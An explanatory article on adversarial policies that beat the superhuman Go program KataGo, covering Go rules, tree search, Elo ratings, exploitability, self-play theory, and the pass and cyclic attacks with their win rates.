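# Adversarial policies against superhuman Go programs and what they show about hidden gaps in AI competence

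## Go, KataGo and how a program's strength is measured

Go is a board game in which two players place black and white stones on a grid and compete to surround the larger area. KataGo, a free program that David Wu released in 2019, plays it better than any human, and no professional expects to beat it on even terms. Yet in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program, the adversary, that beats KataGo in nearly every game. The adversary makes only legal moves, and beginners can beat it. It wins because its moves draw KataGo into a blunder that an ordinary club player would avoid. Explaining how such a strong program can make such a crude mistake requires a little Go, an account of how KataGo picks its moves, and a look at the basis for calling it "superhuman".

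### The rules

A full-size board has 19 lines each way, which cross at 361 points. Black moves first, the players alternate, and a stone never moves once it is on the board. Stones of one colour that touch along a line form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group is captured and comes off the board. A group with one liberty left is in atari, meaning that the opponent can capture it on the next move. A lone stone in mid-board has four liberties, and a long group may have a dozen. Players count liberties to work out how many moves a capture would take.

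An eye is an empty point, or a small pocket of them, that a group surrounds. A stone that the opponent plays there has no liberty, so the move fails unless it fills the group's last liberty. The opponent can therefore capture a group with one eye by filling every outside liberty and then playing into the eye. Two separate eyes make a group safe, since the opponent would have to fill both at once. Players call such a group alive. They call a group dead if it can neither make two eyes nor escape, even while its stones are still on the board.

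A group without two eyes can also survive by capturing one of the groups around it first. Two hemmed-in groups then race to fill each other's liberties, and the one with more liberties usually wins. A player who misjudges such a race can lose dozens of stones in a single move. KataGo makes this kind of mistake against the adversary, and the group it loses forms a large ring.

In a ko, Black captures a single stone and White could immediately capture the stone that took it, restoring the earlier position. Because this could repeat forever, the ko rule forbids the immediate recapture. White has to play elsewhere first, usually making a threat that Black must answer. Superko extends the ban to any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board.

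A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, a player gets one point for each intersection that their stones occupy or surround. White also gets a bonus for moving second, called komi, which Wang and colleagues set at 6.5 points.

People finish a game by agreeing which stones are dead and removing them before counting. The Tromp-Taylor rules, a compact rule set common in computer Go, have no such step. An empty region counts for Black only if it touches no white stone, so one hopeless white stone can deprive Black of the whole area around it unless Black captures the stone before passing. Wang and colleagues used these rules but automatically removed stones inside an enemy group that no sequence of moves could capture. They chose this version because KataGo had trained on it more than on any other. KataGo had the rules as an input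 and its optional settings for human-style play were off, so its losses came under rules it had trained on.

Players of unequal strength can have a close game if the weaker one takes Black and starts with extra stones on the board, called handicap stones. The Korea Herald's *S. Korea’s top Go player Shin Jin-seo becomes first pro to beat* values two of these stones at about 18 points.

### How KataGo chooses a move

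KataGo belongs to a line of programs that began with Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. A year later AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength without learning from any human games, though it needed a great deal of computation. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) kept the basic design but greatly reduced the computation required. KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of DeepMind's work, after about 1.4 GPU-years of computation, compared with the roughly 74 GPU-years that Wu estimates ELF used.

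KataGo is built around a neural network. The network's input includes the positions of the stones, the last five moves, the komi and the rules in force. The input also marks stones that have exactly one, two or three liberties. The network has to infer higher liberty counts from the pattern of stones.

Two of the network's outputs matter for play. The policy assigns a probability to every legal move, as a guess at which moves are worth considering. The value estimates who will win from the current position. Wu added other outputs, such as a prediction of who will own each point at the end, mainly because they speed up learning. The result of a game provides only one bit of information, whereas a map of ownership shows which parts of the board the network misjudged.

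KataGo can play straight from the policy, without looking ahead. Normally it searches first, by a method called Monte Carlo tree search. The search builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each pass, or playout, starts at the current position, follows a line of moves down the tree until it reaches a position that is not there yet, adds that position, and has the network evaluate it. At every step on the way down, the search picks the move $c$ with the highest score on this formula:

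$$V(c) + 1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1+N(c)}$$

Here $V(c)$ is the average evaluation of the positions found so far beyond move $c$, $P(c)$ is the probability the policy gives to $c$, and $N(c)$ is the number of playouts that have gone through $c$. The sum in the numerator runs over all candidate moves. So the search favours moves with a high average evaluation, and adds a bonus for moves that have a high policy probability and have seldom been tried.

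Some invented numbers show how this behaves. Suppose 100 playouts have gone through three candidate moves, with evaluations on a scale from 0 (lost) to 1 (won):

| Move | Policy | Average value | Playouts so far | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0.60 | 80 | 0.694 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.55 | 19 | 0.715 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.455 |

The next playout goes to B because the search has already tried A so often that A's bonus has nearly vanished, even though A has the better average. If the averages stay as they are, the search will not return to C until the tree has roughly 1,600 playouts. If C is the only move that saves a large group, a search of a few hundred playouts will therefore try it only once.

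After the last playout, KataGo generally plays the move that the search explored most. Search effort is usually measured in visits, the number of positions the program examines before it chooses a move. Wu tested KataGo at 1,600 visits a move. In a July 2026 match, the program could weigh 26,000 variations within a 20-second limit, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. More visits make KataGo stronger because they correct errors in the network's initial evaluations. But every evaluation in the tree comes from the same network. If the network misjudges a whole class of positions, the search keeps averaging the same error until some line of play is long enough to reach the capture.

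### Training by self-play

KataGo learned from self-play, meaning games against copies of itself, starting with random moves and no human examples. In each training cycle, the current network plays games against itself, using search. The policy then trains to reproduce how the search divided its playouts among the moves, so that the next network's first guess is closer to what the previous network found only after looking ahead. The value output trains to predict which side won. Periodically, a new candidate plays 200 games against the current network and replaces it if it wins at least 100.

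Two of Wu's training choices affected which games KataGo learned from. He mixed random noise into the policy at the start of each search, with a weight of one quarter, so that the program would sometimes examine moves it would otherwise ignore. He also gave only about one turn in four a full search of 600 playouts (1,000 after the first two days). The other turns got a quick search, so the same computing budget yielded more finished games. His main run lasted 19 days and produced 4.2 million games.

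The network that Wang and colleagues attacked, here called the 2022 network, came from a much longer training effort. Volunteers took over the training in late 2020, supplying computing time from their own machines. The 2023 paper estimates that the 2022 network's training used about 57 million games and the equivalent of at least 15,881 days of computing on a single V100, a graphics card common in machine learning. Almost all the positions in those games came from two copies of KataGo playing each other.

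### Ratings and what they assume

Chess and Go players usually express strength as an Elo rating, a number whose only meaning lies in differences. If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has $R_B$, then

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

Two players with equal ratings have even chances of winning, and a player rated 400 points higher has odds of ten to one in their favor. The difference in ratings can also be estimated from results. Wu's KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo, just under 60%, which implies a lead of 69 points (give or take 36).

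No one had played the 2022 network against top professionals under match conditions, so Wang and colleagues estimated its rating through a chain of other programs. They started with ELF OpenGo at 80,000 visits, which had won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. They took this to mean that ELF would beat the best human at least 90% of the time, and so rated it 400 points above that player. They then used the chain to estimate the rating of the 2022 network without search, and worked up from that to its ratings with more visits.

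| Player | Visits per move | Estimated Elo | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top human in 2022 | – | 3845 | public rating list |
| ELF OpenGo, prototype | 80,000 | at least 4245 | 20–0 against professionals |
| ELF OpenGo, final version | 80,000 | at least 4395 | about 150 points above the prototype |
| KataGo, 2019 | 80,000 | at least 4395 | slightly stronger than final ELF at 1,600 visits |
| KataGo, 2019 | 1,600 | about 3561 | about 834 points lost with fewer visits |
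| 2022 network | no search | about 2738 | won 27 of 3,200 games against the row above |
| 2022 network | 8 | about 3063 | about 325 points above no search |
| 2022 network | 512 | about 4500 | about 1,762 points above no search |

By these figures, the 2022 network plays like a weak professional without search, reaches the level of the world's top 500 players at 8 visits, and becomes stronger than any human somewhere above 128 visits. At 512 visits it is rated 655 points above the top human, which corresponds under the formula to winning about 98 games in 100.

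The anchor for this chain of ratings is uncertain. Wang and colleagues point out that twenty straight wins are statistically compatible with a true win rate as low as 83%, which would lower every program's rating in the table by roughly 120 points. That would matter little for the 512-visit figure. Some independent evidence also supports the low end of the scale. On the Go server KGS, a slightly earlier KataGo network playing without search ranked at about the level of a top-100 European player, though people play less seriously there than in tournaments. DeepMind had rated AlphaGo Zero's network without search at 3,055, on a similar but not identical scale.

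A deeper assumption is that strength is transitive: if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, by a margin equal to the sum of the two gaps. Each player gets one number, which is supposed to predict their results against every opponent. This works tolerably well among players who all try to play good Go, but it gives no sensible rating for the adversary. The adversary's results against KataGo would imply a rating well above 4500, while its losses to amateurs would imply one far below 2738.

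The people who run KataGo's training acknowledge a milder form of the problem, warning on the training site that the published ratings may be somewhat inflated because the networks play only other KataGo networks. They say the rating games involve a variety of networks "to avoid rock-paper-scissors", but these networks are all close relatives. A weakness that all of them share and none of them exploits would not affect the ratings.

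### KataGo in 2026

KataGo is still in training, and the volunteers' run has generated more than 106 million games. Version 1.17.0, released in July 2026, was the first official release to support transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models. The project describes its transformer networks as stronger and more efficient than its earlier designs. In late August the run began switching its self-play games to the new networks.

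That same July, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone handicap, a rare direct comparison between the program and a human. The match marked ten years since AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. Shin lost the first game and won the next two, by 4.5 and 11.5 points, as The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reported. The result was an upset, since Shin had put his own chances at about 10%, according to Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」…囲碁世界1位の申真諝九段、1敗の後に2連勝で逆転* (2026). The same article reports an estimate that the AlphaGo of 2016 would need three stones to play evenly with today's KataGo. The Korea Herald adds that KataGo had never lost an unofficial two-stone game to a professional, and that some professionals had lost to it with four stones.

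Three games are too few to establish the size of the gap between Shin and KataGo, and Shin would not claim that he could beat it consistently with two stones. The games suggest that the gap is smaller than the six stones some analysts had talked of, but not that it has closed. Shin said before the match that an even game against AI is currently impossible to win, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

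Shin won by playing Go very well. He built territory, followed a standard sequence of more than 50 moves without error, and cut a large white group in two at the right moment. Several newspapers called him the first professional to beat KataGo. That is true of official matches, but Wang and colleagues had already reported in 2023 that people who had learned the adversary's method were beating KataGo with no handicap.

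## Average strength, worst-case strength and exploitability

An Elo rating measures average-case performance, or how well a player does against the opponents it usually meets. Worst-case performance is how well the player does against the opponent best able to beat it. KataGo's average-case performance is superb, but the adversary showed that its worst-case performance is very poor. Game theorists' standard measure of worst-case performance is called exploitability.

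### The definitions

In game theory a strategy is a complete plan, which fixes a move (or the odds of each move) for every position that could arise. Write $u(\sigma,\pi)$ for the average payoff to a player who follows strategy $\sigma$ against an opponent who follows $\pi$. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Every finite game of this kind has a minimax value:

$$v=\max_{\sigma}\min_{\pi}u(\sigma,\pi)=\min_{\pi}\max_{\sigma}u(\sigma,\pi)$$

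The middle expression is the most the first player can guarantee, however the opponent replies. The right-hand expression is the lowest value the opponent can hold that player to. The two are equal, and a pair of strategies that achieves this value is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by switching strategy if the other doesn't.

A best response to $\pi$ is a strategy that earns as much as possible against $\pi$. The exploitability of $\pi$ is how much a best response earns beyond the value of the game:

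$$\text{exploitability}(\pi)=\max_{\sigma}u(\sigma,\pi)-v$$

Black and White have different chances in Go, so theorists usually count games in pairs, with each player taking each colour once. This makes the game symmetric, so its value is zero. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, exploitability runs from 0 (no opponent can expect to win more games than it loses against this player) to 1 (some opponent wins every game).

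Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%, with a win worth 1 and a tie worth 0.

| Opponent always plays | Opponent wins | Opponent loses | Opponent's gain per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Paper | 40% | 30% | +0.1 |
| Scissors | 30% | 40% | −0.1 |

The best response is to always play paper, which makes the player lose 0.1 per game. Mixing the three replies gives a weighted average of the figures in the last column, so no mixture does better than always playing paper, and the player's exploitability is 0.1. A player who chooses each option a third of the time has an exploitability of zero.

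That equilibrium player also never profits from anyone's mistakes. Against an opponent who plays scissors half the time and rock and paper a quarter each, the rock-heavy player gains 0.025 per game and the equilibrium player gains nothing. So in rock-paper-scissors, avoiding exploitation can mean gaining less against weak opponents. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that Go, by contrast, has no fundamental trade-off between average-case and worst-case performance, which is one reason they expected it to be a favourable place to build a robust program.

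### Topping the pool and losing every game

Suppose a rating pool has three members. A beats B in 90% of games, B beats C in 90%, and A beats C in just under 99%. The Elo formula fits these results perfectly, with a gap of 382 points between A and B and the same gap between B and C, and A is clearly the best player. A fourth player, X, is outside the pool. X loses every game to B and C but wins every game against A. A's exploitability is therefore 1, the highest possible, but games within the pool would never show it.

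*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) uses rock-paper-scissors to show that a player who looks plainly inferior may belong to a cycle that the observer has only partly seen. Someone who has only watched rock play paper will conclude that paper is the better strategy, because they haven't seen scissors beat paper and lose to rock.

If X joins and everyone plays everyone equally often, B scores 67% overall, A 63%, C 37% and X 33%, so A is no longer first. If two more players identical to C then join, A returns to first place, with 77% to B's 76%, although nobody has changed how they play. The ranking depends on which kinds of player are in the pool and how many there are of each, but exploitability doesn't, because it is a maximum over all possible opponents.

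### Why self-play should have removed the weakness

KataGo's training gave some reason to expect low exploitability anyway. A program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength, and that opponent gains from any mistake it can find. Wang and colleagues note that self-play therefore tends to find the easy exploits and train the program out of them.

In 1951 the mathematician George Brown proposed fictitious play, a model of learning in which each player repeatedly chooses a best response to the opponent's average behaviour so far. Julia Robinson proved the same year that in two-player zero-sum games the players' average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium, where exploitability is zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) describes how later work brought fictitious play closer to machine learning. David Leslie and Edmund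 Collins showed in 2006 that approximate best responses can be good enough. Brown's version treats a whole game plan as a single choice, which is exponentially wasteful in games with many moves. In 2015 Johannes Heinrich and colleagues introduced a version that updates play decision by decision, and then one that learns from sampled games of self-play.

The averaging matters because a learner that responds only to its latest version can cycle. If it starts with rock, it learns paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the one before, and the fourth is the same as the first. A fictitious player that starts with rock also moves to paper, but it responds to the whole history of play. Its choices still come in runs, but its average play approaches a third each of rock, paper and scissors.

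The theorem's guarantee never applied to KataGo, because its training differs from the idealised version in three ways. The current network plays a copy of itself rather than an average of all its predecessors. Each training step improves the moves only in positions that these games reach, rather than finding a best response among all possible strategies. And the theorem concerns the limit of endless play, while KataGo's tens of millions of games cover a tiny fraction of Go's positions. At most, one could hope that self-play would come close to what the theorem guarantees.

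Balduzzi and colleagues spell out when that hope is reasonable. Call a game transitive if every player $x$ has a rating $f(x)$ such that the result between two players is simply the difference:

$$\phi(x,y)=f(x)-f(y)$$

The Elo formula turns the same kind of difference into a probability of winning. In either case, a player who beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones, so self-play steadily produces stronger players. Self-play also has an advantage over training against a fixed weak opponent, because a learner that already wins nearly every game gets almost no signal about how to improve.

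At the other extreme is a purely cyclic game, in which each player's wins are exactly balanced by losses elsewhere. Their example is the disc game. Each player is a point on a disc, and the payoff to $x$ against $y$ is

$$\phi(x,y)=x_1y_2-x_2y_1$$

This is the product of the two points' distances from the centre and the sine of the angle from $x$ to $y$. Any point away from the centre loses to a point a quarter-turn behind it, which loses to a point a further quarter-turn back. A self-play learner can therefore go round the disc forever, improving against one opponent while getting worse against another. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game of the kind they study is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. For Go, the question is how large the cyclic part is among strong players.

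### Do strong players form cycles?

One influential view was that the gap between a strong player's average and worst-case strength should be small. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that the strategies in games people enjoy have a common shape. When strategies are arranged vertically by strength, and the width at each height represents the amount of non-transitivity (cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), the result is supposed to look like a spinning top. It is narrow at the bottom, among players who lose on purpose, very wide in the middle, and narrow again towards perfect play. The intuition is that styles counter one another among middling players, while at the highest level the outcome depends mostly on skill.

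"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go has very long cycles of strategies at middling levels of skill, where each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. In the proof, the board is split in half and each player begins by filling only their own side. Each side has 180 points, and the order in which a player fills them can encode an identity number of about 1,000 bits. Once both players have read each other's number, they look up in a table which of them is supposed to win, and play accordingly. Since the table can contain any pattern of results, it can contain a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. Nobody who wanted to win would play like this, so the theorem doesn't show whether cycles are shorter among the strongest strategies.

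The evidence for a narrow top comes from experiments. For most of the games they studied, Czarnecki and colleagues generated about 1,000 players, including some designed to lose, by running standard search algorithms with different depths and random seeds. They used a 3×3 board for Go. They found a Nash equilibrium of the whole pool, removed the strategies in it to form the top cluster, and repeated the process on the rest. The clusters were largest at middling strength and smaller towards both ends, though even the strongest clusters sometimes contained more than one strategy.

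Wang and colleagues present their result as a challenge to this hypothesis. KataGo beats human professionals, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. If the hypothesis means that results involving a player as strong as KataGo should be mostly transitive, it failed here by a wide margin, because the cycle includes both amateurs and a program much stronger than the best humans.

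The result also rules out a useful version of the simplest model that Czarnecki and colleagues discuss, in which strategies fall into layers and every member of a higher layer beats every member of a lower one. KataGo, the amateur and the adversary beat one another in a cycle, so they would all have to be in the same layer, and that layer would tell us very little about skill.

But Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that real games don't divide so neatly, and their theorem about clusters is weaker. Under the theorem, the best mixture of strategies from a higher cluster at least breaks even against the best mixture from a lower one. The Go cycle is compatible with this. If the pool contained only KataGo, the amateur and the adversary, and each win in the cycle were certain, the equilibrium would play each of them a third of the time, so all three would be in the top cluster. The theorem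 doesn't guarantee how one member of a cluster will fare against a particular opponent.

The Go result is also consistent with the claim about the very top. Nobody can exploit a perfect player, so cycles must disappear at perfect play. KataGo could be far above any human and still far enough from perfect play for many cycles to remain. The 3×3 experiment could hardly have settled this, because none of its players had trained to beat one specific opponent. The paper warns that a learning algorithm told to beat a given opponent may find a very weak strategy that does so, and cites exploits that people found in OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2. According to the paper, such cycles affect human players less than they affect training algorithms.

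I therefore think the Go result is evidence against inferring from the spinning top hypothesis that strong players are hard to exploit, more than against the hypothesis itself.

### Why an adversary gives only a lower bound

Ideally, researchers would compute KataGo's exploitability exactly, but this could require searching the entire game tree. Poker researchers did an exact calculation for heads-up limit Texas hold 'em, a two-player form of poker with about $10^{14}$ decision points. Go has around $10^{172}$ possible positions, which is far too many to search in full.

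A fixed victim does make the problem easier. Its replies become part of the environment, and the search for a best response becomes a single-player task that a learning program can attempt. What comes out is a good response, with no assurance that it is the best one. Since the maximum over all strategies is at least as large as the payoff of any particular strategy, an adversary that wins a share $w$ of its games, split evenly between the colours, establishes only that

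$$\text{exploitability}(\pi)\ \ge\ 2w-1$$

If an adversary wins 90% of its games against a victim, the victim's exploitability is at least 0.8. A 40% win rate is no evidence of a weakness, because a copy of the victim would win half its games. A successful attack therefore proves that the victim has a weakness, but a failed one may just mean that the attacker wasn't good enough.

Timbers, Bard and colleagues, in *Approximate Exploitability*, built a general method for finding such lower bounds, which combines learning with a search that uses the victim's own policy. They first tested it on games small enough to have exact answers, where it usually recovered at least 95% of the true exploitability. One of these tests also shows that exploitability doesn't measure how hard a player's flaws are to find. In Leduc poker, a miniature form of the game, a player who always folds and a rough approximation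 to equilibrium play have almost the same exploitability (1 and 1.01), but the approximation was much harder for the method to exploit.

Timbers and colleagues then compared two Go-playing variants of AlphaZero, the more general successor of AlphaGo Zero. Both searched 800 positions a move, but one learned its evaluations from the final results of games and the other from its own estimates 25 moves later. The second was stronger, winning about 77% of the games between them. It also looked easier to exploit, since the learned opponent won roughly 40% of games against it and 20% against the weaker variant. The researchers conclude that someone who picked a program by head-to-head results could end up with the more fragile one. That's plausible, but both of the learned opponent's win rates are below 50%, so neither shows that a variant is exploitable in the strict sense.

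Timbers and colleagues got much higher numbers by changing how they trained the attacker. They started it against a victim with almost no search and increased the victim's search in steps up to 800 visits. They report results of "around 90%" in the text. Wang and colleagues read the accompanying graph as showing a win rate of 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits. If the win rate is 65%, exploitability is at least 0.3. Only the attacker's training changed, so the increase shows how loose these lower bounds can be.

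This victim, a private replica of AlphaZero, may not have been superhuman. Wang and colleagues estimate that at 800 visits it played at least as well as a top-200 professional and possibly better than any human. The result is therefore solid evidence that a program of professional strength can be exploitable, but it only suggests that a superhuman one can be.

A win rate can't distinguish an exploit from better Go. An attacker that won 65% of its games by playing better overall would yield the same bound without revealing a particular blind spot. Wang and colleagues therefore also looked for non-transitivity, where a third player loses to the victim but beats the adversary. They tracked how much computation the adversary used, to rule out simply training KataGo for longer than the victim. A more efficient training method could still produce a stronger player with little computation, but they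 would hesitate to call that an attack.

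## How the adversaries were trained and how often they won

The attack on KataGo grew out of earlier experiments with simulated robots. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked programs that control jointed robots in two-player contests such as a penalty shoot-out and sumo wrestling. Other researchers had trained these programs by self-play against random earlier versions of their opponents, for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze each program and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training. The new opponent could observe the victim's actions but had no access to its network. It was rewarded only for winning, at the end of each bout.

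In one contest, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the time, while the adversary won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted pose, and the runner fell over without being touched.

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the runner fell because of what it saw by replacing its reading of the blocker's position with a constant. The blinded runner did worse against an ordinary blocker, which won 78% of bouts instead of 47%, but it won 99% of bouts against the adversary. Strange behaviour alone wasn't enough to beat a runner that could see, since a blocker that moved at random and one that lay limp each won less than 1% of the time.

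The method worked less well in other contests. In sumo, a wrestler who falls loses at once, so the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One of three victims fell over in 88% of bouts while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of bouts, which was worse than ordinary opponents managed. The method did poorly in sumo with four-legged bodies, which have fewer joints for the adversary to position. Retraining the runner against its adversary cut that adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but a newly trained adversary beat the retrained runner by tripping it.

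These victims all performed below human level, so a runner that collapses when it sees an opponent lying down may just be bad at running. Tseng and colleagues write that the robot experiments left open whether the victims were vulnerable only because of their limited ability. KataGo was a better test because general weakness can't explain its losses.

### Training against a frozen KataGo

Wang and colleagues also kept their victim fixed during training, but they gave the attacker slightly more access. It could feed any position to KataGo's network and read the outputs, but it could not see the network's weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this much access. During a game, the attacker could do only what a normal player can. In a concurrent study, Lan and colleagues made KataGo play badly, at under 50 visits, by adding two stones of their choice to the position. Wang and colleagues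 object that an attacker who can force moves on an opponent could just as well make it resign.

The adversary is trained much as KataGo is, except that it plays against a frozen victim instead of a copy of itself. It learns only from positions where it is to move, because learning from the victim's turns as well would teach it to imitate the victim. Wang and colleagues call this victim-play. The adversary's network is small, and one evaluation takes about a fiftieth of the compute that the 2022 network needs.

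The main change is in the search. In self-play a program can predict its opponent's moves from its own network, because the opponent is a copy of itself. An adversary that did this would be planning against the wrong player. Wang and colleagues therefore use a modified tree search. When it is the victim's turn in the tree, the search draws a move at random from the victim's policy. When it is the adversary's turn, the search picks the move $c$ with the highest score on a formula much like KataGo's:

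$$V_A(c)+\alpha\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'}N_A(c')}}{1+N_A(c)}$$

Here $P(c)$ is the probability the adversary's policy gives to the move, and $\alpha$ sets how much the search explores. The subscript $A$ means that the averages and counts include only finished games and positions with the adversary to move. This matches the training, in which the adversary's network never learns from positions where the victim is to move.

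A hypothetical example shows why this search finds traps. Suppose a move by the adversary wins the game unless the victim finds one particular reply, and the victim's policy gives that reply a probability of 2%. Ordinary search looks for the opponent's best reply, so it soon finds the one that saves the game and rejects the adversary's move. In the modified search, the victim misses that reply in about 98 of 100 playouts, so the search rates the move as excellent.

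This version, called A-MCTS-S (S for sample), assumes the victim plays directly from its policy, so it underestimates a victim that searches. A recursive version, A-MCTS-R, is more accurate because it runs the victim's whole search at each of the victim's turns, but this multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. For an adversary using 600 visits against a victim using 4,096, a single move would take roughly 2.5 million evaluations. Wang and colleagues trained with A-MCTS-S.

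The adversary starts with random weights because the attacker has no access to the victim's weights. A random start also encourages the search for weaknesses over simply learning to play better. An untrained adversary loses every game to KataGo, so it can learn almost nothing from the results alone. It can still learn from lost games through KataGo's extra outputs, such as the prediction of who will own each point.

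The adversary trains against a curriculum of increasingly strong victims. The KataGo project publishes its old networks, so the adversary can start against a weak one and move on once it wins more than half its games. The longer of the two curricula had 28 stages. In the first 11, the victims progressed from a small early network to the 2022 network, all without search. The remaining 17 kept the 2022 network and raised its search in steps, mostly by doubling, from 2 visits to 131,072. In these stages, the adversary had to win more than 75% of its games to advance.

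### The pass attack

The first adversary trained only against victims without search. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) against the 2022 network playing without search. Its training took about 92,000 games and 20.4 GPU-days on V100 graphics cards, 0.13% of the compute that Wang and colleagues estimated was used to train the victim.

This adversary secures one corner of the board and scatters stones across the rest, where KataGo surrounds them. KataGo then passes, apparently far ahead, and the adversary passes too, which ends the game. Because the scattered stones are still on the board, KataGo scores nothing under Tromp-Taylor rules for most of the area it has surrounded, while the adversary scores its corner.

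Wang and colleagues examined 250 of these games. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them, and won the three in which it didn't pass. After its last stone in each game, its network predicted a chance of winning above 99.5% and, on average, a winning margin of 134.5 points. But it was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points. Wang and colleagues suspect that the positions were too unlike those in KataGo's self-play games for its estimates to be accurate. The adversary's own network predicted a 98.6% chance of winning, close to the true rate of 98.8%, which shows that networks of this kind can learn to judge such positions.

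A little search defeats the pass attack. At 8 visits, KataGo lost only 15% of games to the sampling version of the adversary. The recursive version won 88% of games at 8 visits but 8% at 16, and neither version could exploit KataGo at 32 or more visits. KataGo needs more search than that to be stronger than any human, so the pass attack had beaten a program of professional strength but did not show whether an adversary could beat a superhuman one.

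### The scoring objection and the patch

One objection to counting these games as defeats is that human players would treat the adversary's stray stones as dead and award the game to KataGo. Some observers speculated that KataGo passed because it had learned to play like a human, or because it was configured to pass.

Wang and colleagues reply that those settings were off and that KataGo had trained on these rules more than on any others. But Wu told them that the rule set made up only a few percent of the training data, or perhaps 10 to 20% ignoring differences that don't matter here. I think both sides have a point. KataGo lost the games, but losing this way is weak evidence about how well it understands Go.

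Timbers and colleagues had run into the same problem. In a 2020 version of their paper, they report that their attacker beat the AlphaZero replica by exploiting how it handled the end of the game, and that humans would have scored the example game in the paper as a win for AlphaZero. The replica's policy gave passing such a low probability that its search didn't explore passing until the very end of the game, when its network rated passing as very likely to win.

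Wang and colleagues patched KataGo so that it could not pass while it had a legal move outside its own secure territory, meaning territory whose surrounding stones the opponent could not capture with any sequence of moves. The pass adversary then lost all 1,600 test games. The patch weakened KataGo only slightly: the patched program won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one without search, and 461 of 1,000 at 2,048 visits. However, it would annoy human opponents because it keeps playing long after the result is clear.

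The patch also created a new weakness. In Go, a *seki* is a standoff in which whoever plays first loses their stones, so both sides should leave it alone. In one example, KataGo, playing Black, would win by 8.5 points if it passed, but the patch forbids passing, so it plays into the standoff and loses by 25.5. Another adversary, which started from an early KataGo network's weights, learned to set up such standoffs repeatedly and beat the patched program, though it lost to the unpatched one.

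Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary, starting from random weights, against the patched program. The patch blocked the passing trick, and the new adversary learned the cyclic attack instead. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then captures the whole ring, because KataGo misjudges the danger to such groups until it is too late to save them. These wins don't depend on the rule for counting dead stones, since the captured stones have already left the board.

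### The cyclic adversary's results

In the main tests, the adversary used 600 visits per move and the victim was the 2022 network. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval, the range of true win rates reasonably compatible with the number of wins (calculated with the standard Clopper-Pearson method).

| Victim's search | Version | Adversary's wins | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
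| None | patched | 1,048 of 1,048 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| None | unpatched | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| 4,096 visits | patched | 1,007 of 1,052 | 95.7% | 94.3–96.9% |
| 4,096 visits | unpatched | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% | 96.1–98.2% |
| 1 million visits | unpatched | 41 of 50 | 82% | 69–91% |
| 10 million visits | unpatched | 36 of 50 | 72% | 58–84% |

The adversary trained only against the patched program but also beat the unpatched one, so it wasn't exploiting a side effect of the patch. At 4,096 visits the victim is far stronger than any human, so limited ability can't explain these losses, a possibility the robot experiments had left open.

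More search helps KataGo. The drop in the adversary's win rate from 97.3% to 82% is too large to be chance, even with only 50 games at a million visits. The further drop to 72% at ten million visits could easily be chance. The interval at ten million visits is still entirely above 50%, so the adversary very probably wins more often than it loses. If those games were split evenly between the colours, the observed win rate implies that KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.44, and the bottom of the interval implies at least about 0.15.

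Ten million visits per move is an impractical amount of search. It takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware and is more than a hundred times what ELF OpenGo used when it beat professionals. To finish the games in reasonable time, Wang and colleagues split each search over 1,024 parallel threads. At a fixed number of visits, more threads tend to make the program weaker, so this victim was probably weaker than one using ten million visits with fewer threads.

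Some of the adversary's losses came from its own mistakes. It lost nine of 50 games against KataGo at a million visits, and in five of those nine it had reached a winning position. It had trapped the ring, but then made a mistake that let KataGo's stones escape. When Wang and colleagues tried the recursive search on those five positions, it found a winning move in every one, so a better attacker could have won more often. Simulating the victim with ten visits was enough in two of the positions, while the hardest took 100,000.

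Giving the adversary more search didn't help. Against the patched program at 4,096 visits, it did best with 128 to 600 visits of its own, and more may have hurt. The adversary wins only on boards of 12×12 or larger, which are also the only boards on which it builds its ring.

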